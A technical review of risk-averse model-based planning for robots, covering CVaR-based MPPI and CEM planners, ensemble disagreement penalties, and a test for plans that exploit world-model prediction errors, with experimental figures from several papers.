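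In simulation, the planner raced a small car around an 11-metre track with ten obstacles for 100 laps. With normally distributed disturbances, RA-MPPI had 80 percent fewer collisions than ordinary MPPI at about the same lap time. It also at least halved collisions when the disturbances were uniform, or when the state had a 2 percent chance of a sudden jump. Both planners used 307,200 rollouts per decision, so the reduction in collisions didn't come from extra computation.

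Yin and colleagues then ran both planners for ten laps on a real car at 1/28 scale. With the CVaR limit, collisions fell from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap, which is still a lot, and the average lap time rose from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds. A graphics processor completed 44 decisions a second with all 307,200 rollouts. The headline speed of about 80 decisions a second applies to a third as many rollouts.

The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from CVaR. Ordinary MPPI planned without disturbances, so leaving room around obstacles did little to improve a plan's score. A planner that averaged the 300 noisy rollouts would also have accounted for the crashes in some of them, but Yin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

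Stricter limits mostly reduced collisions further, but performance got worse with α = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5. Loosening the limit to α = 0.7 and 0.6 helped.

### Noise is different from model error

RA-MPPI assumes that the nominal model is an unbiased estimate of the real system, meaning that $F(x,u) = E[\tilde{F}(x,u,w)]$, where F is the nominal model, $\tilde{F}$ the real noisy dynamics and w the disturbance. All 300 noisy rollouts therefore scatter around the nominal model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

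A CVaR score can still be too optimistic if the model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that a car will pass an obstacle with 10 centimetres to spare, and disturbances move the car sideways with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. About 2 percent of the noisy rollouts hit the obstacle. If the model overestimates tyre grip and the real car passes 8 centimetres closer to the obstacle than predicted, the true gap is only 2 centimetres and the chance of a collision is 34 percent. With a cost of 60 for a collision and 10 otherwise, the CVaR at 0.9 computed from the model's rollouts is about 21, which is lower than the true average cost of about 27.

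CVaR offers some protection against wrong probabilities. It equals the highest average cost possible after reweighting the predicted outcomes, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely. At α = 0.9, it therefore allows for collisions being ten times as common as predicted, or about 23 percent in this example. But reweighting can't account for an outcome that appears in none of the rollouts. If the model wrongly predicts that a gripper will pass through the corner of a block, a small random disturbance of the gripper won't correct the error.

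### Minimising CVaR directly

Wang and colleagues use CVaR as the whole score instead of as a penalty above a threshold. Their method, RS3, rolls out each candidate under many samples of the uncertain quantities, such as the starting state, a physical parameter or the disturbances, and computes the CVaR of the resulting costs. It then converts each candidate's CVaR into a weight. An exponential weighting function gives the MPPI update, while one that falls off smoothly around a cut-off gives a version of CEM with a soft boundary for the elites.

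RS3 had lower costs than SDPG, a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy to minimise CVaR. On the cart-pole, with a noise level of 1.0 and α = 0.9, the CVaR of the final costs was 304 for RS3 and 618 for SDPG. On a pendulum at the same noise level, the values were 178 and 180. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to RS3 replanning as it went, while SDPG's trained policy stayed fixed. They don't compare RS3 with the same planner minimising the average cost, so these figures are little evidence of the benefit of CVaR itself.

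Their experiments with unknown parameters show how much a risk-averse planner depends on the parameter values it considers. In one, the pole on the cart weighed 0.1 kilograms, but the planner started with a range of possible masses averaging 5 kilograms. Minimising CVaR over this range without updating it failed to swing the pole up. When a particle filter updated the range from measurements, the planner learned the true mass and swung the pole up.

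Replanning with CVaR also raises the problem of time inconsistency, where a plan that is optimal at the start can stop being optimal later even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a car has a 10 percent chance of hitting gravel at the start of a drive, for a total cost of 60. If it avoids the gravel, it can take a path that always costs 14 or a riskier one that costs 10 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise. At the start, the CVaR at 0.9 is 60 for both paths, because hitting gravel accounts for the entire worst tenth of outcomes. The riskier path has the lower average cost, which is a reason to plan on taking it. Once the car has avoided the gravel, the recalculated CVaR is 40 for the riskier path and 14 for the other, so the planner switches. Yin and colleagues blame time inconsistency for the poor performance of their strictest limit.

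One remedy is to apply CVaR separately at every step, which keeps decisions consistent over time. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on route planning for planetary rovers, objects that it's unclear what many compounded CVaRs mean. The result can be extremely cautious. If each of 25 steps independently has a 10 percent chance of costing 1, the total has a CVaR at 0.9 of about 5.4. Applying CVaR at every step gives 25, the total if every step incurs the cost.

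### Taking the tail over models

When the rollouts come from an ensemble, CVaR depends on whether the tail is taken over members or over all the particles pooled together. With five members, CVaR at 0.8 over members is the worst of the five members' predictions. Pooling the particles gives a different score, because the worst particles may come from several members.

Suppose each of five ensemble members simulates five particles. For plan X, every member predicts a cost of 10 for four particles and 30 for the fifth, so the members agree that the outcome is random. For plan Y, four members predict 10 for every particle and one predicts 30 for every particle, so the members disagree about a system with no randomness.

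| Score | Plan X: noise | Plan Y: disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all particles | 14 | 14 |
| CVaR at 0.8 over all particles | 30 | 30 |
| Average cost under the worst model | 14 | 30 |
| Each model's CVaR at 0.8, averaged over models | 30 | 14 |

To guard against model errors, the planner should average the cost over each member's particles and then take the tail over members. If any member predicts the chosen plan's average cost correctly, the true average can't exceed the worst member's prediction. Like a disagreement penalty, this guarantee fails if all five members share the same mistake.

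Five ensemble members give only a coarse estimate of the tail, and every α from 0.8 upwards selects the same model, the one with the worst prediction. The worst prediction is a maximum over the members, so it rises as the ensemble grows, whereas CVaR at a fixed α converges. If predictions are normal with standard deviation s, CVaR at α = 0.8 approaches about 1.4s above the average.

### Cautious adaptation

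In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) tested both a tail score and a more specific penalty. Their method, CARL, trains an ensemble in many varied environments where crashes do no harm, then uses it in a new environment where they do. For example, it trains with simulated cars of different widths, then drives a wider one. The ensemble's predictions spread out because it can't identify which environment it is in.

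One version of CARL scores a plan by the average reward of the worst half of all its particles, which is CVaR at α = 0.5. The other subtracts a penalty for the predicted probability of catastrophe, such as touching the edge of the road, from the average reward. This version needs training data with labeled catastrophic states. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the same kind of planner scoring plans by average reward alone. All three continued to learn in the new environment.

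The tail score had mixed results. It helped on a cart-pole with a much longer pole than in training, where both cautious versions earned more reward than the other methods from the first attempt. On a running robot with a disabled front foot, however, the tail score earned about 750, compared with almost 1,200 for plain averaging and about 1,400 for the catastrophe penalty. On a robot hand rotating two balls larger than those in training, it also earned less than plain averaging and dropped the balls more often.

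Zhang and colleagues conclude that avoiding low rewards wasn't enough to keep the running robot out of states such as its head hitting the ground. A low reward is an indirect sign of danger, and the worst half of the particles can include many slow but harmless runs. The catastrophe penalty was the only method that completed the turn with the widest car. With it, the planner slowed down, swung wide, and sometimes backed up before finishing the turn.

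### A 2026 planner for tight spaces

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, compute CVaR over an unknown physical quantity. A simulated robot arm has to put a box into a slot with 8.75 millimetres of clearance on each side, but the camera's error in locating the slot has a standard deviation of 12 millimetres. The planner represents its belief about the slot with 16 particles, each a possible position and width for the slot, and updates their weights as new images arrive.

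An MPPI planner rolls each of 64 candidates out under all 16 particles. Its score is

$$E[C] + 0.5\,\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C) + 250\,\max\left(0,\ \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(-M)\right),$$

where M is the smallest safety margin along the rollout, taking account of distance and contact force. If the CVaR of −M is zero or less, its VaR is too, so the plan is safe with probability at least α under the planner's belief.

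| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in the tail | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Successful insertions | 55% | 73% | 82% |
| Trials with outside contact | 27% | 0% | 0% |

More caution improved success here because a collision usually ruined the insertion. The evidence is weak, though, because each setting had only 11 trials, and the rise from 55 to 82 percent is a difference of three trials. Enwerem and colleagues also report a 50 percent success rate for a rival planner that uses only the average slot position, which is impossible with 11 trials.

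The safety guarantee holds only for the exact problem, which the planner approximates with 64 candidates and 16 particles. Extending the guarantee over several decisions means adding up their allowed failure probabilities, so at α = 0.9 the guaranteed chance of safety reaches zero after ten decisions, or half a second of motion. Each decision also took about 1.2 seconds to compute, 24 times too long for real-time control. Enwerem and colleagues didn't test a planning model that differed from the simulator in ways the belief didn't cover, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with such errors.

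### Penalising noise and rewarding disagreement

RAZER, a CEM planner by Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, treats the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. It penalises aleatoric uncertainty and gives a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of a disagreement penalty. Its score is

$$\tilde{C} = \hat{C} + w_a\sum_t \sigma^{a}_t - w_e\sum_t \sigma^{e}_t + w_s\sum_t \mathbf{1}[p_t > \delta].$$

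Here $\sigma^{a}_t$ is the noise the networks predict at step t, $\sigma^{e}_t$ is their disagreement, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region. The last term adds a large penalty for every step where $p_t$ exceeds δ. To calculate $p_t$ quickly, RAZER fits a Gaussian to the particles at each step and assumes the forbidden region is a box.

In one test, an agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges. The shortest is exposed to random gusts of wind, the second is slightly longer and has no walls, and the third is the longest but has walls. During training without a bonus, PETS found a way over the second bridge and hardly explored anything else. RAZER, which had a bonus, explored much more of the map.

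Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same well-trained model. PETS succeeded in only 58 percent of 50 runs because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. RAZER's noise penalty raised success to as much as 96 percent. With a very large penalty, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly.

In another task, a robot arm had to carry a box across a table, but noise loosened its grip on one side of the table. RAZER slid the box through the noisy area before lifting it, and dropped it in fewer than 20 percent of runs even when the noise was considerable. This test used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so it shows the effect of penalising noise without any model error.

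The bonus makes sense when the machine can survive a bad result and learn from it. Suppose a known route costs 10 per trip, and a new one costs either 6 or 20 on every trip, with equal probability. Trying the new route once costs 3 more than the known route on average. The planner can then keep the route with the lower cost, saving an average of 2 on each later trip, so the trial reduces the expected total cost if at least two more trips follow. If the bad result is a crash costing 500, this takes more than 120 later trips. With a frozen model, the trial never reduces the expected total cost, and the bonus sends the planner where its predictions are worst.

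Separating the two uncertainties matters because more data reduces disagreement about the windy bridge but not the randomness of the wind. A bonus for total uncertainty would therefore keep drawing the agent back to the bridge. The limit on forbidden regions makes exploration safer only to the extent that the model can predict danger in the unfamiliar states where the bonus sends the agent.

### How lucky plans pass a risk check

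Vlastelica and colleagues note that a planner like PETS detects a risky situation only if one of its sampled particles fails. A CVaR estimate from a few rollouts has the same weakness.

Now suppose that each rollout of plan A independently has a 10 percent chance of a crash. The probability that ten rollouts contain no crash is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. In that case, the estimated CVaR at 0.9 is 10 instead of 60. Even before any selection, the estimate averages only about 43.

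If all 300 candidates carry this risk, about 105 look perfectly safe. Mixing in safe plans doesn't solve the problem. If half the candidates resemble plan A and half resemble plan B, about 52 of the risky ones show no crash and score 10. CEM with 30 elites fills every place with them, although CVaR was supposed to make it choose plan B. More rollouts per plan help quickly:

| Rollouts per plan | Chance that a risky plan scores below 18 | Expected number among 150 risky plans |
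|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 52 |
| 20 | 12% | 18 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.05 |

Detecting rarer crashes takes more rollouts. With RA-MPPI's 300 rollouts, a plan with a 10 percent crash risk is very unlikely to show no crashes, but a plan with a 1 percent risk shows none about 5 percent of the time. Among 1,024 plans with a 1 percent risk, about 50 would show no crash.

The planner can also apply the same disturbances to every candidate. A gust that makes one risky plan fail then tends to make all the similar plans fail too, so fewer of them pass by luck. However, the search can adapt the plan to those particular disturbances.

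In *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) optimised plans under a CVaR limit using 50 fixed samples of the uncertainty, then checked each plan on 10,000 new ones. For a drone flying between uncertain obstacles, the limit was 0 and the median CVaR over 30 runs was between 0.00 and 0.04, depending on the risk level. For a car passing a pedestrian, the median CVaR stayed below the limit. The median share of trajectories that broke the safety constraint also stayed within the chosen risk level. They used a gradient-based optimiser, so a search over thousands of random plans could overfit the samples more.

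They also prove that tightening the limit by a small margin protects against this error with high probability. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Lew and colleagues note that the bound is conservative and that far fewer samples often suffice in practice.

Fresh rollouts can provide a similar check inside MPPI or CEM. Testing only the 30 elites with 50 new rollouts each takes 1,500 rollouts, compared with 15,000 for all 300 candidates. A plan with a 10 percent crash risk that passed the original test by luck has only a 0.5 percent chance of completing all 50 new rollouts without a crash. If all the elites fail, the planner needs a safe fallback or another search. Because the new rollouts come from the same model, they can expose a plan that passed because of favorable noise, but not a crash that the model never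 predicts.

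## Testing whether a search ends in model errors

Executing a plan can reveal an error that the model makes in every rollout. In a preprint, Tian and colleagues test whole planners this way. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not when executed. They compare such plans to adversarial examples, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that they optimised until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. A planner optimises actions against a world model in much the same way.

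### Executing the plan after every iteration

The test needs a set of problems, each with a start and a goal, and a planner with its usual settings.

1. Run the planner once on each problem, without replanning.
2. After every iteration, take the plan that the planner would return if it stopped there, and execute it from the start.
3. Record the plan's predicted cost, its true cost and whether it reached the goal.
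4. Plot both costs and the success rate against the number of iterations.
5. Take the problems that the plan of at least one iteration solved, and compute the share that the final plan fails. This share is the adversarial rate.

If a 30-iteration search finds plans that solve 80 problems at some iteration, but its final plans solve only 60 of those, the adversarial rate is 25 percent. Problems that no iteration solves are excluded, so failing to find any working plan doesn't raise the rate.

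For a world model that works on images, the predicted cost is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal image, both as encoded vectors. The true cost is the same distance computed from the frame that the simulator reaches. Because both use the same cost function, any gap between them comes from the prediction.

The test requires no training, but each problem needs up to 30 executions from the same start. This is easy in a simulator, slow on a real robot, and unacceptable where a failed plan could do damage. Tian and colleagues suggest trying about 50 problems first. If the planner solves 40 of them at some point, an adversarial rate near 10 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A trial this small can therefore distinguish a rate of 50 percent from 8 percent, but not 14 percent from 8 percent.

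A low rate can also occur when the planner doesn't exploit the model at all. Suppose 90 of 100 problems are solved at every iteration, while in the other 10 the plan ends at the edge of the goal region, and each iteration moves its endpoint in or out with equal probability. Nearly all 10 will count as solved at some point and about half as lost, for a rate of 5 percent. The success curve helps distinguish this from exploitation, because random movement of this kind leaves the curve flat.

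### Lower predicted cost, fewer solved problems

The main experiments use two released world models, DINO-WM and LeWM, the latter from *LeWorldModel*. DINO-WM predicts the features that a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, computes from each frame. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent must pass through a door into another room, and in Cube, a robot arm must move a cube. The planner is CEM with the common setting of 300 candidates, 30 elites and 30 iterations.

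| | Wall, DINO-WM | Cube, LeWM | TwoRoom, LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 148 | 200 | 200 |
| Success at the best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Success after 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Problems solved at some iteration | 122 | 152 | 165 |
| Of these, failed by the final plan | 64 | 25 | 12 |
| Adversarial rate | 52% | 16% | 7% |

On all three tasks, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200. On Wall, the true cost fell until iteration 11, when success peaked, and then rose. Running CEM for 60 iterations instead of 30 reduced success further, to 0.28.

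The success curve understates how many plans go wrong. On Cube, success fell by only four points, but the final plans failed 25 problems that earlier plans had solved. Later iterations solved other problems, which hid much of this loss. On Wall, 82 percent of the problems were solved in at least one iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56 percent. The plans evidently go wrong at different times on different problems, which limits how well any fixed stopping point can work.

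Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from individual iterations on Wall and measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. The share was 85 percent at iteration 10 but 44 percent at iteration 20, where more than half of one candidate's apparent advantage over another was therefore model error. If the errors are independent of the true costs, as in the earlier examples, the error variance rose from about 0.2 to 1.3 times the variance in true cost. This can happen even if the model gets no worse, because the candidates' true costs become more alike as CEM narrows its search. Errors that mattered little at first can then decide the ranking.

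Seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. The seven include both CEM and MPPI, and all three world models in the study (the third is JEPA-WM).

The released TwoRoom model had poor statistics in its normalisation layers. Re-estimating them cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7 to 10 percent.

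### Why replanning can hide the problem

Most benchmarks for these models report whether an episode succeeds with replanning. Replanning lets the agent try again from wherever a bad plan left it, so an episode can count as a success even if the first search ended in an adversarial plan.

On Wall, CEM alone succeeds in 88 percent of episodes after its second plan, compared with 39 percent for a single search of 30 iterations. Part of the difference comes from the released protocol, which stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to deteriorate. The first plan under this protocol succeeds in 54 percent of episodes, so the second plan succeeds in about three quarters of those where the first failed.

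The 88 percent may be the number that matters for a simulated agent in an empty room. It is of little use for judging a machine that can't recover from its first mistake, and it would mislead an engineer who gave the same planner more iterations to get better plans.

### Why the prediction gives little warning

The planner could reject failing plans without executing them if some feature of the prediction distinguished them from plans that work. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and tested whether each of several scores could separate later plans that still worked from those that failed.

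| Score | AUROC, Wall | AUROC, Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Chance is 0.5. The predicted cost is uninformative because the planner has already lowered it for every plan. Novelty scores, which measure how much predicted states differ from the training data, fail for a related reason. A search for a goal image favours plans whose last predicted state resembles a real frame at the goal. In all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the last predicted state was as close to the training data as a real frame was.

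The planned actions were slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of actions outside the recorded range reached an AUROC of 0.63. On Cube, where only 3 percent of the actions left that range, no score based on action size exceeded 0.56. There, the model mispredicts unusual combinations of individually ordinary actions.

These results cover scores from a single model. The comparison doesn't include ensemble disagreement, which Tian and colleagues tested only as a penalty during the search.

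### Reading the actions back

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that supposedly produced each predicted state. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) uses these actions to add a consistency test to the planning cost. It trains an inverse-dynamics network to infer the action between two consecutive states. Given a predicted transition, the network should return the action that the planner put in. If it returns a different one, the planner's action probably wouldn't cause that transition.

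In *ACID*, adding the mismatch to the planning cost improved results on all six tasks and all four world models tested. With LeWM and replanning, success rose from 70 to 74 percent on Cube and from 76 to 88 percent on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must match a target pose. The success rates are all even percentages, which is consistent with 50 episodes. The gain on Cube would then be two episodes. The method assumes that two consecutive observations identify the action between them.

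That assumption fails for the world models Tian and colleagues studied, because they predict one state for every block of five actions. Suppose an agent's position changes by the sum of its actions. The blocks (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) lead to the same place. A network given only the states before and after a block can do no better than predict the average block, perhaps 0.4 for every action. The second block gets a mismatch of zero, while the first gets a squared mismatch of 3.2, although the model's prediction is equally good for both. A penalty on single actions therefore lowers the scores of sound plans whose actions are uneven within a block.

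Their round-trip check compares only the sum of each block. On TwoRoom, a network could predict this sum almost perfectly (an R² of 0.96), while its predictions of the single actions were no better than a constant guess (−0.04). For a plan of H blocks, the mismatch is

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\| g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\right\|^2,$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted state before block t, $s(a_t)$ the planned sum of the block and g the sum that the network reads back. The planner then ranks plans by

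$$\tilde{C} = \hat{C} + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat{C})}{\sigma(r)}\,r,$$

where σ(·) is the standard deviation over the current candidates. This is a pessimistic score with r as the uncertainty estimate and a penalty weight κ that the planner recomputes at every iteration. At β = 1, a plan whose mismatch is one standard deviation higher needs a predicted cost one standard deviation lower to keep its rank. The scaling comes from *ACID*. In its experiments with LeWM, the gains on three tasks added up to 20 percentage points with the scaled weight and to at most 14 with any of the constant weights tested.

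The check can work without identifying failing plans one by one, as long as the failing plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by κ, exceeds its advantage in predicted cost. Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 4, and a sound plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. The planner picks the sound plan once κ exceeds two thirds.

At iteration 20 on Wall, 80 percent of a difference in predicted cost still carried over to the true cost with the check, compared with 44 percent without it. The network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and it increased planning time by 0.2 and 3.1 percent, respectively.

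### Where the check helps

All the success rates in this table are for a single search without replanning.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
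| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success rates in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, significantly in five. In the other six, it brought no significant gain, and success rates fell in five. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving such planners unchanged, so the test is useful for deciding whether to add the check.

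The dividing line falls between a planner that lost 15 of 104 problems (14 percent) and one that lost 15 of 178 (8 percent). The line isn't sharp, because these rates differ by only about one and a half standard errors.

Reacher is an exception. CEM lost almost half of the problems it had solved there, but the check gained only four points. Reacher's actions are torques on the arm's joints, and their effects don't simply add up over a block, so the sum of the torques is a poor quantity to read back.

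With replanning, the check raised the success rate on Cube from 70 to 81 percent. On Wall, it raised the first plan's success rate from 54 to 66 percent, but the rate after two plans barely changed, from 88 to 89 percent.

A wrong prediction can still pass the round-trip check if it looks like a real transition for the planned actions. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. After extra training to make actions readable from predicted states, some of the paper's world models encoded the actions in a way that had little to do with real transitions. A network trained on those predictions read the actions back easily but failed on real frames. A round-trip check that used such a network would approve plans merely because the model had written the actions into its predictions.

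Tian and colleagues avoid this by training their network on real frames, as *ACID* does. Chen and colleagues found that, for ordinary LeWM models, a network trained on real transitions had an error on predicted transitions within 4 percent of its error on real ones on each of three tasks. For a Push-T model with the extra training, the gap was 25 percent. They measured these errors on recorded actions, and the errors may differ on the plans a planner chooses.

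### Comparing remedies on Wall

Wall is the task on which Tian and colleagues compared the most remedies. All the figures are for CEM with DINO-WM and no replanning.

| Remedy | Success | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 52% |
| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 | not reported |
| Clipping actions to the recorded range | 0.52 | 37% |
| Stopping early, at an iteration chosen on separate problems | 0.56 | not reported |
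| Penalty on disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 | not reported |
| Reading back single actions, as in *ACID* | 0.64 | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels | 0.82 | 5% |

Clipping helps on Wall because many of the failing plans there use oversized actions. It lowered success from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. On Wall, early stopping matched the best single iteration but was well below the check, which ran for all 30 iterations.

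The disagreement penalty recovered about half as much as the fine-tuned model did. It used the released predictor and four newly trained ones, with the same scaling as the check. The difference between 0.61 and 0.76 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but Wall is the only task on which Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble. Wall is also unusual because they could trace the model's errors to a specific fault in its training data.

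### A fault in the labels

In the recordings for Wall, each unit of action moves the agent by two units in the video frames but by one unit in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned from both, and it predicts only half of the change in position that an action causes. If a plan's actions add up to 20 units, the model predicts that the agent will move by 20, while the simulator moves it by 40. With a wall in the way, this error can put the agent in the wrong room.

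Validation error couldn't reveal this, because the held-out recordings contain the same fault. A model that learned the wrong rate perfectly would score perfectly on those positions.

To confirm the cause, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the released model on corrected positions. CEM's success rate rose to 0.82 when the corrections came from the simulator and to 0.85 when they came from the video frames. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems the same fine-tuning gave a success rate of 0.42 with the original labels and 0.84 with the corrected ones.

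The fault may also explain why the disagreement penalty did only moderately well, although the paper doesn't test this. Training with squared error pulls every predictor towards the average label for a given input. If all the labels show half the true movement, all five predictors will learn to predict half the movement, whatever their starting weights. Bootstrap samples wouldn't change this, since the labels in every sample have the same fault. The predictors' disagreement would therefore reflect only chance differences between training runs, not the error they share.

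Scaling the penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a small disagreement more weight but doesn't increase the disagreement on plans that exploit the shared error. Calibrating κ on held-out recordings, as an engineer might with an ordinary ensemble, would also fail, because the recorded positions would match the predictions.

Still, the penalty raised success from 0.39 to 0.61, so the disagreement must have carried some information, perhaps because the failing plans used unusually large actions, on which the predictors extrapolated differently. Five predictors may also have been too few, or they may have shared errors for some other reason, such as having the same image encoder. Executing the failing plans and checking whether all five predictors err in the same direction would help settle the question. Adding a predictor trained on corrected labels would also help, because it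 should disagree with the others exactly where the fault matters.

The round-trip network learned from the same recordings, so its success also needs explaining. If the model had reproduced the recorded transitions exactly, including the faulty positions, the network would have recovered the planned sums and there would have been no mismatch. Tian and colleagues show an example in which the sums in the final CEM plan are inconsistent with the plan's own predicted states, so those predictions must have differed from the recordings in some further way. The check therefore penalises plans for which the search has pushed the model into inconsistent predictions, rather than detecting the label fault itself. On Wall, those plans tend to be the ones that exploit the fault.

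### Evidence from other planners

Other researchers have seen a longer search make a plan worse, though on a smaller scale. Tian and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Boney and colleagues in which the true return fell over the planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes two cases in the same simulated scene, with two versions of a world model. With the released version, the plan found after four planning updates had a predicted cost of 19.7, and the task succeeded. After eight or twelve updates, the predicted cost was down to 10.3, but the task failed. With the second version, the task succeeded after eight updates and failed after twelve, while the predicted cost fell from 21.7 to 7.5. The paper does not determine the cause, but lists errors in the dynamics model, a poor distance measure and later decisions in the episode as possibilities.

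Jia and colleagues predict a similar pattern from their analysis of fixed candidate sets. Once the errors are large compared with the real differences between candidates, a larger search lowers the predicted cost much more than the real cost.

On Push-T, more search seems to help or do no harm. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a single plan succeeded in 12.5 percent of episodes with a small search and in 67.4 percent with the released budget of 9,000 candidates. With the same total number of candidates, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports 96 percent success on Push-T for both 8 and 30 CEM iterations with another world model, so the last 22 iterations did not change the success rate. Both results agree with the low adversarial rates that Tian and colleagues measured on this task.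 Because more search helped one planner and made no difference to the other, no single number of iterations suits every planner.

Many planning failures have causes other than model errors. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned dynamics with the true environment and kept the same CEM budget and cost function. The success rate barely improved, and fell on one task, because the search still didn't find good plans. Alrasheed and colleagues gave CEM ten times as many candidates on three manipulation tasks that it had failed, and it still failed all 60 episodes. They attribute this to the score, because their planner compares a short rollout with a goal far beyond its end.

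*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) distinguishes prediction errors from flaws in the cost function by executing 128 candidates from CEM's final iteration. The prediction is at fault if ranking the candidates by their true costs would have led to a nearly optimal choice, and the cost function is at fault if the true costs also favour a bad plan.

The adversarial rate alone isn't enough to make this distinction, because a bad cost function can also lead a search away from a plan that works. Alrasheed and colleagues found an example in a task where a robot had to close a drawer and the goal was 20 steps away. With five-step rollouts, 75 to 95 percent of random action sequences scored better than an expert's. With 20-step rollouts from the same models, the expert's actions scored better than every random alternative. A longer search using the five-step score could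 move away from the expert's actions even if every prediction were exact. Predicted and true cost would then both fall while success declined, unlike on Wall, where the true cost rose.

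## Where disagreement penalties fail and what else can be done

On Wall, a disagreement penalty helped CEM less than correcting the training labels did. The penalty can be too small for a bad plan, either because all the ensemble members make the same mistake or because the search has found a plan on which they happen to agree. It can also be too large for a good plan that the recordings don't cover. In some tasks, the members disagree most in places that have little to do with danger, so the penalty steers the planner the wrong way.

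### Errors that all members share

Write the cost that member b predicts for plan i as

$$\hat{C}_{bi} = C_i + m_i + d_{bi},$$

where $m_i$ is an error common to all members and $d_{bi}$ is member b's own error. Averaging over the members reduces the individual part but leaves $m_i$ unchanged. The spread across members depends only on the individual errors, so $m_i$ has no effect on the penalty.

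If two plans both have individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the shared error is 0 for one and −10 for the other, they receive about the same penalty. Raising κ increases both penalties by about the same amount. Adding ensemble members makes the estimate of the 0.5 more precise but leaves the shared error of −10 unchanged.

The label fault on Wall is one source of shared errors, and hidden variables are another. If driving records don't show whether the road was icy, and most of the drives were on dry roads, every network will predict almost as much grip as on a dry road. More recordings of the same kind only make the networks' predictions more alike. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the result of an executed plan or a reading from a sensor that measures ice.

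### Uncertainty in the wrong places

Wang's workshop paper (2026, *Learning from World Feedback*) describes a planner that collided more often with a disagreement penalty than without one. A simulated robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances with lidar, a laser range finder, but has no direct information about how the obstacles move. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or hits something.

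At each decision, the planner samples 50 action sequences of ten steps. It scores each by the predicted final distance to the goal, a small control cost and κ times a risk term. Wang kept the model and planner fixed and changed only the risk term.

| Risk term | Collisions, κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 5 | AUROC for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
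| Time until an obstacle is close | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

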